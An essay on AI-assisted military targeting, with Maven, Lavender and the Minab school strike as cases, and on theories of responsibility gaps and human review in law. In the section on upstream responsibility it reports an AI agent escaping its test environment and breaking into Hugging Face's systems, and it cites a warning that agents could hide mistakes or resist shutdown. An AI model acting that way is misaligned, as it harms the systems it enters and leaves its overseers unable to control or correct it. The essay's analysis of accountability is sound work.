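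Since late 2024, Maven has also used Anthropic's large language model, Claude. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can ask for a list of radar stations or missile batteries, for example, in order of strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Pentagon moved to replace Claude in 2026, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

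"Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," said Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, in Al Jazeera's *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in war against Iran*. He added that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. Some of that work bears directly on the final decision. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* lists estimating civilian harm among the tasks that Maven's tools support.

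### A target every 86 seconds

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 342 a day, or one every four minutes.

These figures do not measure how long anyone spent reviewing a target. If the ten reviewers in the benefits office work at the same time and each spends ten minutes on a case, the office still finishes an average of one case a minute. Staff may also have prepared many targets long before the war. A missile base that analysts checked carefully in January would still count towards the total for 28 February.

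Working time per target would be a better measure, and it depends on the number of staff. CSIS quotes an assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. If each cell had to handle 1,000 targets in a 12-hour shift, the 2,000 people would have a combined 24 hours of working time per target, and the 20 people would have about 14 minutes. The Iran campaign may have had far more than 20 people checking targets, so these figures only illustrate how much the time can shrink when software replaces staff.

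### The case for Maven

Those 14 minutes may allow more analysis than they seem to. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. At that rate, 24 hours of work would include about 43 minutes of analysis. If Maven did all the gathering, the smaller cell could spend all 14 minutes analysing each target, about a third as long as before, with a hundredth of the staff.

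Speed also has military value, because a missile launcher may move or fire while analysts are still collecting printouts from separate systems. And a map that shows civilians and friendly forces next to the target could prevent mistakes. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once led Centcom, told Task & Purpose that he favours using AI to help select targets because it can process so much data. David Deptula, who planned air attacks in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports the process from AI that controls it.

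Pentagon data from 2024, cited by the Air Force Times, show that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30%. CSIS says that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises and that it speeds up decisions without making them less rigorous. But the exercise result that CSIS quotes compares only performance and staff numbers, and doesn't include an error rate for either cell.

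Commanders can use the time Maven saves to check the same number of targets more carefully or to strike more targets. CSIS describes the first day in Iran as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, so commanders seem to have used at least some of that time to strike more targets.

### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The building was once inside the base, but a wall went up between them between 2013 and 2016, according to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites UN and Iranian officials who say at least 168 people died, including over 100 children under 12. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives a toll of at least 175.

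The Trump administration first blamed Iran. On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that a US military investigation had preliminarily found that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting data may have led to the strike. Centcom officers had reportedly worked out the coordinates from old Defense Intelligence Agency data.

Later reports suggest that the military had chances to catch the mistake. Years before the war, an analyst noticed changes at the site and left a note. Investigators regard the missed note and computer systems that did not exchange data as the two central failures, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In July, CNN's sources said that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence and that this contributed directly to the strike, according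 to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". Klare writes that, according to Centcom's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but he still considers AI's role unclear. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review saw overreliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) relays these findings, but its headline mentions only AI among these causes.

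A general from outside Centcom took over the investigation and submitted a first version in April, but Centcom has held it since, according to members of Congress cited by Egypt Independent. *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that lawmakers publicly demanded the findings in July. In October, Bloomberg reported that the document had been nearly complete for months. Advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff that it would not be published until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have released it. In Bovens's terms, Congress is a forum that has asked its questions and is still waiting for the actor to explain itself.

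### Old data or too little time

The strike on the school in Minab may have resulted from a database failure that could have happened without AI. In May 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military agency, and US databases still listed the embassy at its old address. Nobody used AI to choose that target, and the air campaign was in its seventh week, so the rush of an opening day did not cause the mistake. The school in Minab was hit on the first day of the war, which suggests that officers had chosen the target before the war began.

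Critics of the campaign's pace can reply that people check targets precisely because military data is often old. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) describes the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions. A recent satellite image would have shown the wall. If officials did bypass warnings while the military was cutting staff, part of the problem was that too few people had too many entries to recheck. The relevant measure of pace would then be how many targets each analyst had to verify in the weeks before the war, which nobody can calculate from the 86 seconds.

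These explanations are compatible, because the strike required both a wrong entry and a failure to catch it. Avoiding either might have saved the school, so it makes little sense to assign each a share of the deaths. The three influences also strengthen one another. A long target list leaves less time for each entry, and an officer who is short of time relies more on the map in front of her. A map that combines 179 sources looks complete, so she has less reason to search for a note elsewhere.

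The Pentagon's review could help to show whether the problem was visibility, attention or tempo. If the analyst's note was in a database with no link to Maven, the problem was visibility, and more time using Maven would not have helped the officers. That finding would partly support Maven's defenders, since the system is meant to connect separate databases. If Maven contained the note but displayed it where nobody looked, the problem was attention. If officers knew the data was old but had no time to recheck it, the problem was tempo.

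### Twenty seconds under Lavender

A more direct claim about review time comes from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that at one stage had marked 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target and approved dozens a day. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes his description of his own contribution as "a stamp of approval". According to the +972 and Local Call report, officers used the time mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

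The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026) quotes Nilza Amaral, a researcher at Chatham House, who puts Lavender's error rate at 10%. If that rate applied to all 37,000 people, the system wrongly marked 3,700 of them. Checking whether a target was a man would have caught few of those errors.

The Israeli military disputed the report. It said it did not use AI to identify militants, the software was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, and no public log confirms the 20 seconds. But the two accounts are partly compatible, because the military described its rules and the officers described what they did. Staff could routinely skip an independent examination that the rules require, which would make them nominal reviewers.

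Applying the 20-second figure to Minab would be a mistake. Noah Sylvia, a researcher at the British defence think tank RUSI, told The National that he expected American officers to be more involved than the Israelis and to take longer, although he called the US record on civilian harm mixed.

### What military rules require

A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify how much time or what information that judgment requires. It was written for weapons that can select and attack targets themselves, whereas Maven proposes targets for a person to approve. A commander could therefore comply with the directive and still approve Maven's targets too quickly to judge them.

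A January 2026 Pentagon memo on AI apparently removed even this requirement, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026). But ARI's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which the AI policy group sent to the armed services committees in June, still treats the directive as current. It adds that federal law does not clearly prevent AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. Also in June, a senator introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*.

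On 16 September, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions made with AI, and that targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. One of them, Steven Feldstein, had earlier said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran* that the scale of AI targeting was what was new about the war.

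The list includes nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses could explain why approval might become a formality, but officers who had approved strikes would have known better how long they spent on each decision and what was on their screens. Cooper's assurance that humans make the final decision does not show that approval is more than a formality, because a person presumably approved the strike on the school too.

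### "No way of knowing"

The military may not be able to identify which of its strikes used AI. In one night in February 2024, American forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. One strike killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing near a parked car in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. Later that month, Schuyler Moore, then Centcom's chief technology officer, said Maven had helped find the targets. According to BNN Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*, she also said Maven did not verify the targets or fire at them.

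The military accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, and The Independent asked about AI in March 2026, Centcom first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI to target him. It then said it had "no way of knowing" whether one of the 85 strikes that Moore had described had killed him. It also said it had found no errors in how analysts vetted the target.

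Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law at Utrecht University, concludes in The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes* (2026) that the military is not keeping records that would let it trace why it selected a target. She inferred this from a spokesperson's reply, and the military may keep better records elsewhere. Practice may also have improved, since the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which runs Maven's image recognition, said in 2025 that the agency had begun to put a standard label on AI-produced intelligence. But a label on an image helps an investigator only if the strike file includes the image.

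Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not cover the technology used in choosing targets. An investigator could therefore clear the analysts without asking what had drawn their attention to the target.

Maven had already directed attention in this way in 2019, during the American raid in Syria on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) recounts that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and the ground commander ordered an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were all farm workers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. Maven's role became public only in 2026, in a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

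### Somalia before and after Maven

In November 2026, Airwars tried to measure Maven's effect on civilians without knowing which strikes had used it. The military introduced Maven's image recognition at a base in Somalia in December 2017, so Airwars compared the two years before with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures, which cover strikes that sources attributed to US forces.

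| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The other 19 deaths came from a rise in that rate to 0.52. Maven might have contributed to both changes, by helping the military find more targets and by leading it to worse ones, but the comparison does not show whether it did either.

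Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. This is a strong rival explanation, because looser rules could have produced more strikes and more deaths per strike without any AI. The counts also depend on what local sources reported, and a few very deadly strikes could change the averages.

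*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) mainly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm, a narrower claim than its headline suggests. This fairly challenges advocates who say AI makes targeting more precise, but it does not show that Maven increased the harm. Shabibi also reports that the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. If the military recorded Maven's part in every strike and released the data, researchers could compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. They would still have to allow for the possibility that officers used Maven on harder targets.

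## Whether responsibility disappears, moves or lands on the wrong person

Suppose the Pentagon published its Minab review, and it showed that an officer had approved the strike from an old database entry she had no time to recheck. People could still disagree about who should answer for the deaths. Some would blame the officer, and others the managers who cut her colleagues' jobs or the engineers who designed her screen. A few might decide that nobody deserves blame. The remedy depends on who is right, because punishing an officer who had no time to recheck a target would not give the next officer more time.

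### Four places responsibility can go

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. He imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is easy to cross, and then drives into a hole. The operator on Earth did not tell it to go there. The programmer wrote a sound program, but the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias thinks blaming either of them would be unjust, because neither had enough control.

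Responsibility can also shift to the people who designed or managed a system. In the 1980s, a computer-controlled radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents. When a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered a dose but displayed an error implying it had not, so the technician would give another. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) notes that the fault lay in the software (which was not AI) and that the lawsuits targeted the manufacturer.

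Elish's term "moral crumple zone" comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. It describes a person who absorbs the blame for a system they had little control over. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's AI had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the Volvo's built-in automatic braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time, was off whenever Uber's software was driving. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault, but did not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors never charged Uber, but the driver, who had been looking down, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

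The fourth outcome is an accountability sink, a term from *The Unaccountability Machine*, a 2024 book by the former banking regulator Dan Davies. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* gives the example of a hotel company whose senior manager cuts the cleaning staff to save money. A guest finds that her room isn't ready and complains to the clerk, who can offer her a voucher but can't hire cleaners. Her complaint never reaches the manager. In Davies's account, a sink blocks feedback like hers, so the people a decision affects cannot influence the system that made it.

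A responsibility gap and a responsibility sink can look the same to the person complaining. In a gap, even a perfect investigation would find nobody to blame, whereas in a sink nobody investigates, though an investigator might quickly find the manager responsible.

| Outcome | Who could answer | Who takes the blame or complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Nobody | Nobody deserves it |
| Shift | Designers or managers | The same designers or managers |
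| Moral crumple zone | Largely designers or managers | The operator |
| Accountability sink | Often a manager | Nobody, because a procedure absorbs it |

One decision can involve more than one of these outcomes. At Cigna, patients could blame the doctor who signed a PxDx denial, while the officials who had written the list of tests heard from very few patients.

### Seventeen years of blame for Flight 447

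Blame can also move long after the event. On 1 June 2009, an Air France flight from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The plane had a conventional autopilot, not AI. It switched off when ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, leaving two fairly inexperienced pilots to fly the plane. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

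Elish describes how the cockpit made recovery harder. Each pilot had a control stick but could not feel what the other was doing with his. When the nose rose to an extreme angle, the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the reading became valid and the warning started again. The plane hit the water 4 minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze. Airbus already knew these tubes could ice up and had begun replacing them on this model, but this plane still had the old ones.

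In 2012, French investigators listed several causes of the Air France 447 crash, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish argues that the certification rules encouraged this. An autopilot meets the rules if it gives a human pilot a specified time to take over. This one had done so, which meant that under the rules only the pilots could have failed.

In April 2023, a Paris court acquitted Airbus and Air France over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, finding some "imprudence" but no certain causal link to the crash (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). On 21 May 2026, an appeals court convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter and called them "solely and entirely responsible" (DW, *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash*, 2026). Each received the maximum fine of €225,000. Together, the fines come to less than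 €2,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal.

The new verdict supports Elish's view that the pilots took too much of the blame, but she does not go as far as "solely", because she accepts that they should have had enough knowledge and time to recover from the stall. She also expects crumple zones to form mainly just after a well-publicised accident, before anyone has investigated. The Therac-25 accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose. Inquiries had found the fault by then, and the technicians escaped most of the blame.

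### The argument in premises

The cases so far suggest an argument that AI can erode institutional responsibility:

1. A person can answer for an outcome only if she has authority, knowledge, the power to change it and enough time.
2. Some AI systems take one or more of these away from the person assigned to the decision.
3. Nobody else acquires them in a form that a forum can reach.
4. So the institution has assigned a responsibility that nobody can exercise.

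The first two premises show only that the assigned person cannot answer for the decision. Suppose reviewers at the benefits office get forty seconds per file, but the head of the office chose that pace, can change it and defends it before the tribunal. Both premises are true of the reviewers, but the head still answers for the decisions. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on premise 3.

### Answering without personal fault

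Premise 1 is too strong if "answering" includes explaining a decision or paying for it. The SEC fined Knight Capital, not its technician, and the Paris court convicted two companies but none of their employees. An institution can owe an explanation, a correction or a payment even if none of its staff did anything wrong.

The premise is more convincing about blame. Matthias holds that a person is responsible only if she knows the relevant facts and can choose freely among suitable alternatives. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a rover through a Martian sandstorm, and each radio signal takes 20 minutes to arrive. Matthias thinks nobody is to blame if the rover falls into a hole. Society shares the cost, as it does with other accidents.

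An institution still needs people or records that can supply its explanations. If the reviewer never formed a reason for refusing a claim, the office can compensate the applicant but can tell her only what the software recommended. It also can't correct the cause of a mistake that nobody understands. Premise 1 should therefore be weakened to say that an institution can explain and correct a decision only if somebody in it has the necessary knowledge and power. The rest of the argument works with this version.

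### Systems that add time and knowledge

Premise 2 covers only "some AI systems", so helpful ones do not refute it. Trauma clinicians made better decisions with AI support, and Epic's newer sepsis model can warn staff hours before they would suspect the illness. These people gained knowledge or time, so anyone who claims that a system erodes responsibility has to identify what the assigned person lost.

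Matthias expects losses of responsibility to become common. He thinks nobody can supervise a machine that has better information than its operator or reacts too fast for the operator to keep up, such as a computer that controls 16 lifts in a 90-floor building. He also argues that a machine that learns while in use must make mistakes its makers cannot predict, because it learns by trial and error. Someone who waits half an hour for one of those lifts and misses an important meeting may have nobody to blame.

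This last reason explains little about Cigna or Knight Capital. Cigna's PxDx system compared codes with a list, and Knight's software followed instructions that people had written. The staff lacked time or information, and a manager can provide either more easily than she can make a learning machine predictable.

A person can also meet all four conditions without making the most important judgment themselves. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, describes a recruiter who receives a shortlist ranked by an AI system, which learned from the firm's old hiring records to predict who will be a "high performer". The recruiter can override it at any time, and the firm knows which decisions she signed. But she never considered what the firm should count as merit, because the ranking had already settled that. Walton calls this an "answerability gap" and thinks better systems will widen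 it, since a good record makes it reasonable to stop checking.

Hiring had a version of this problem before AI. A recruiter who used a printed checklist in 1990 had probably not written it, but she could send a rejected applicant's question to the head of personnel, who could explain the criteria. Walton's case is more worrying if nobody in the firm can explain the criteria because the system derived them from thousands of past decisions. Even then, somebody chose the records and the label "high performer", and that person could answer for those choices.

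### The people upstream

People make similar choices about any AI system when they buy it, set its thresholds and decide who will work with it. These choices are a problem for premise 3.

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped from its test environment through an unknown security flaw. It then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agent took about 17,600 actions over several days, without a person directing each one. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, objects to the idea that the model "went rogue". Before the agent acted, people at OpenAI had decided to instruct it to pursue advanced attacks, make it less likely to refuse and rely on containment that failed.

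Kiener (2025) argues more generally that AI creates an abundance of responsibility, in which many people are responsible for the same harm. If so, premise 3 will often be false.

A defender of the premise can reply that people upstream make choices about a system without knowing what it will do in a particular case. Matthias dismisses statistics for a similar reason. He thinks knowing that 97% of lifts run almost perfectly doesn't help anyone decide who is responsible when one goes wrong.

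A head of office may be unable to explain why the software misread one family's rent, but it seems she can still answer for exposing the family to that risk. If she accepted a known error rate, she can explain why she accepted it, what it would cost to reduce it and how the office finds the people it has wronged.

It is harder to hold the person who bought the system responsible. A tribunal that hears one family's appeal may be unable to examine how she bought it, and is even less likely to have power over the vendor. UnitedHealth's patients needed more than two years to get a court order for documents about the design of nH Predict. Sharing responsibility among many people can make this worse, because each can blame the others, as in the problem of many hands.

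DeBardeleben agrees that firms should answer for their agents, but he thinks penalties work differently on people and AI. A scientist who loosens a safety check to make a failed experiment look successful knows she is risking her career. An AI agent has no career to lose, so a penalty can influence it only through controls the firm put in place earlier. Giving agents a stake in their own future might not help. DeBardeleben warns that such agents could learn to hide their mistakes or resist shutdown.

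So premise 3 is usually false if it means that nobody upstream had a real choice, but often true if it means that no forum can hold the people upstream to account in time to help anyone. This suggests that crumple zones and accountability sinks are more common than true responsibility gaps.

### Doubts about the gap

Some philosophers doubt that true responsibility gaps exist. In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) defines a gap as a case in which a system's autonomy is the reason nobody is responsible for what it does. He imagines an engineer who builds a self-driving vehicle whose behaviour she cannot predict. She sends it out without trying to reduce the risks, and it injures bystanders. However autonomous the vehicle was, she is plainly responsible because she was negligent.

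Responsibility gaps can therefore arise only when everyone took reasonable care and nobody meant any harm. But careful people are usually also blameless when their ordinary machines hurt someone. Königs sees little reason to believe in responsibility gaps until someone identifies conduct that would deserve blame with an ordinary machine but not with an autonomous one.

One possible answer compares the machine with a person instead of with another machine. Under Johannes Himmelreich's definition, which Königs quotes, a responsibility gap also requires that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible. A social worker who left a woman's delirium out of a summary would have to answer for the omission. If Gemma leaves it out after the council has chosen and tested the model carefully, perhaps nobody is responsible. Königs objects that the comparison is vague, since the human might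 have had an excuse too. That is true, but professions have settled expectations about ordinary omissions, so the comparison is often clear enough to use.

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Himmelreich argues that the case for responsibility gaps wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons cause harm. A commander can be responsible because she is in command, even if she did not choose each target. This argument works well when she knew the weapon's limits and could have decided not to use it. It works less well if her superiors gave her the system and a deadline, although they also made a choice in that case.

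Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020) that technology creates no such gap, because responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new kinds of machines. He has also proposed designing systems that respond when their users demand answers. Walton replies that software can explain an output without becoming the party who must answer for acting on it. Practices also change slowly. The passengers' families waited 17 years for a conviction over an autopilot, a technology far older than machine learning.

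Königs adds that responsibility gaps would matter little even if they existed. His own argument partly answers the common worry that gaps would encourage harmful behaviour, because careless people would still be responsible and would still have a reason to take care. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that a gap means something is missing that ought to be there, so nobody can accept that gaps exist without seeing them as a problem. Königs anticipated this in a footnote, saying that if gaps are problems by definition, he would deny that they exist.

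Much of this exchange is about how to define "responsibility gap". *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) argues that the existing definitions are defective and proposes splitting the concept in two. An applicant who lost her flat may care less about the definition than about getting the decision corrected and receiving compensation. The office can do both without settling whether anyone was to blame.

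### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, thinks some responsibility gaps are good. If the benefits office has one emergency flat and two families who need it equally, whoever chooses will leave a family without a home and may carry the guilt for years. People sometimes cope by persuading themselves that the choice was easy or by passing it to a colleague, who then carries the guilt. A machine could make the choice without suffering, but Danaher thinks we get this benefit only if we accept that nobody answers for the result.

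This argument is persuasive when the two claims really are equal, though a lottery would spare the official just as well and would be easier to explain. It is less persuasive about the decisions that led to the choice. Somebody set the budget that paid for only one flat, and somebody judged that the two families' needs were equal. The responsibility gap that spares the official could also shield those people from questions about their decisions.

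Davies came to a similar view of accountability sinks. In Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he says he set out to write about how terrible they were and then had "an attack of intellectual honesty". He argues that a modern economy cannot work if an individual must personally own every decision. People also want judges to follow written law and not their own prejudices, which means judges give up some personal control over the outcome. Davies now cares more about restoring people's ability to reach those who make decisions about them. By that standard, a benefits office could apply a rule without exceptions, as long as refused applicants could reach someone with the power to change it.

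### A result that no reviewer supports

Responsibility can also disappear when everyone is careful and the software works perfectly. In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit examine how a group's judgments can differ from its members' judgments. They call one form of this problem the discursive dilemma.

Suppose the benefits office may stop a tenant's payments only if her income has risen, her rent has fallen and she has another home available. Three reviewers read the file and disagree about the evidence.

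| | Income has risen | Rent has fallen | Other home available | Stop payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reviewer C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | Yes, 2–1 | No, 3–0 |

If a program asks only for the three findings, takes the majority on each and applies the rule, the office stops the payments even though all three reviewers think it should continue them. This doesn't require AI, since a clerk with a paper form would get the same result.

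The office could instead let the reviewers vote on the outcome. The payments would then continue, but if an auditor asked why, the office would have to report majority findings that called for stopping them. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that when questions are logically connected in this way, no procedure can do all of the following: accept every consistent set of individual views, count all members equally, treat every question by the same rule, and always produce complete and consistent group judgments. The program avoids the conflict by letting the findings determine the outcome, so it doesn't treat every question by the same rule.

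*Responsibility Voids* (2011), by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees, introduced the term "responsibility void" for a committee decision for which no individual member is morally responsible. In *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2012), they hold that a person is responsible for an outcome if she acted as an agent, contributed causally to it and had an opportunity to avoid contributing. A contribution counts as causal if it is a necessary part of some set of acts that is enough to produce the outcome. Like Thompson's test, this prevents a member of a large majority from escaping responsibility on the grounds that the motion would have passed without her vote.

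Reviewer A clearly contributed to stopping the payments. The votes on income and rent were both 2–1, so if she had changed either of her "yes" votes, the payments would have continued. But she could have done that only by misreporting what she thought the evidence showed. If a dishonest vote does not count as a real opportunity to avoid the outcome, then neither she nor her two colleagues are responsible for it, which leaves a responsibility void.

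That responsibility void covers only the reviewers. Somebody decided that the program would not ask them about the outcome, though one extra question on the form would have shown that all three objected.

List and Pettit would also hold the office itself responsible. They think a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can understand and judge its options, and controls what it does. The benefits office could meet these conditions, since it can notice a strange result and redesign its form. Without group responsibility, people might also organise themselves so that none of them has to answer for what the group does. But the office could pay a penalty from public money and leave the form unchanged, so it helps to follow Thompson's advice and also look for whoever could have redesigned the organisation.

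### What people feel and whom they blame

People may also feel less responsible than they are, or blame someone who does not deserve it. In the drone experiment by Faas and colleagues, participants felt less responsible but did not shift that responsibility to the developer. If premise 3 is right, something similar should happen in real institutions.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes a study of people using self-driving cars. The more they trusted the system, the less likely they were to stay aware enough to take over. They generally said they accepted responsibility for the car, but their sense of agency, the feeling that they controlled what happened, had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control when something went wrong. What people say about responsibility in a questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to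 what they will do at the wheel. The study measured intentions, which can also differ from behaviour on a real road.

Other experiments test whom outsiders blame. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car that killed a pedestrian. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than they otherwise would. This fits Elish's account, in which the human takes blame that belongs partly to the system.

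Advice from AI can also protect the person who follows it from blame. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) reports an experiment in which 2,000 American adults judged a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI system had recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor less harshly if she had accepted the advice than if she had rejected it. When it had recommended unusual care, she got no similar protection from rejecting the advice and giving standard care.

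If real juries and tribunals think this way, a doctor who disagrees with a conventional recommendation takes a personal risk. She may accept it to protect herself, even if she has time to examine the patient and good reasons to choose differently. Both experiments used short hypothetical stories, while a real court would hear evidence about how the system worked and how much time the doctor had. But people also form opinions from short news reports, often long before a court hears the case.

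### Whether AI destroys institutions

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the Boston University law professors Hartzog and Silbey make the much stronger claim that current AI systems are likely to destroy civic institutions such as the rule of law, universities and the free press. They call these systems a "death sentence" for civic institutions. Such institutions can adapt because people in them hold defined roles, challenge one another and take intellectual risks. Hartzog and Silbey think AI erodes expertise, short-circuits decisions and isolates people from each other.

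They argue that the danger comes from how the systems are built, so careful deployment would offer limited protection. Some evidence fits parts of this account. After clinics in Poland introduced AI, their doctors found fewer growths when working without it, and many programmers stopped looking for faults once an automatic check had passed. But a temporary fall in performance is much less serious than the collapse of a hospital, and neither study tested whether people became isolated.

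The differences between similar systems are harder to reconcile with the thesis. Gemma's summaries played down women's illnesses, but Llama 3's showed no significant difference between men and women. Call workers in Allegheny County could often correct a wrong risk score because they still had the original records and the skills to use them. If the danger came from the basic design of AI, choices about models and working conditions should matter less than they did in these cases.

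Causes other than AI may also explain the erosion of responsibility. Davies blames decades of debt-funded takeovers and cuts to middle management, which removed many of the people who used to pass information up to senior managers. A Working Library describes AI as an escalation of what organisations could already do well without it, which is create accountability sinks. On this view, a company that scrapped its AI system would keep most of these sinks.

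Institutions have also corrected some of these failures. Journalists exposed Cigna's 1.2-second reviews, regulators fined Citigroup, and a judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over its records. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that these corrections depended on newsrooms, regulators and courts whose own staff could still investigate. If those bodies also came to rely on summaries they could not check, they might miss similar failures. The thesis is therefore most worrying when it concerns those bodies, because a court that cannot explain its own decisions may have nobody above it to question them, whereas an insurer still has to face a court.

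## Human review in law and in practice

When a court or regulator examines an automated decision, it often asks whether a person reviewed it. Human review is the safeguard lawmakers use most often. They may require a person to make the decision, approve a system's recommendation, or reconsider the result if the affected person complains.

Suppose the benefits office handles 4,800 cases a day, so that each of its ten reviewers has one minute per case. A reviewer still takes part in every decision, but whether the law helps applicants depends on what else it requires, such as enough time, the information she needs, or working conditions that let her pay attention to it.

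### The word "solely"

The best-known rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on them, as a refusal of housing support would.

The article makes exceptions when full automation is necessary for a contract with the person, when she has explicitly consented, or when EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her side and contest the decision. A national law could therefore let the benefits office do without reviewers.

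Without such a law, the office needs a human in the process. Adding one signature is not enough to stop a decision from being "solely" automated, under guidelines that European data-protection authorities revised in 2018. The authorities wrote that oversight must be more than a "token gesture", that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and that she should consider all the relevant data.

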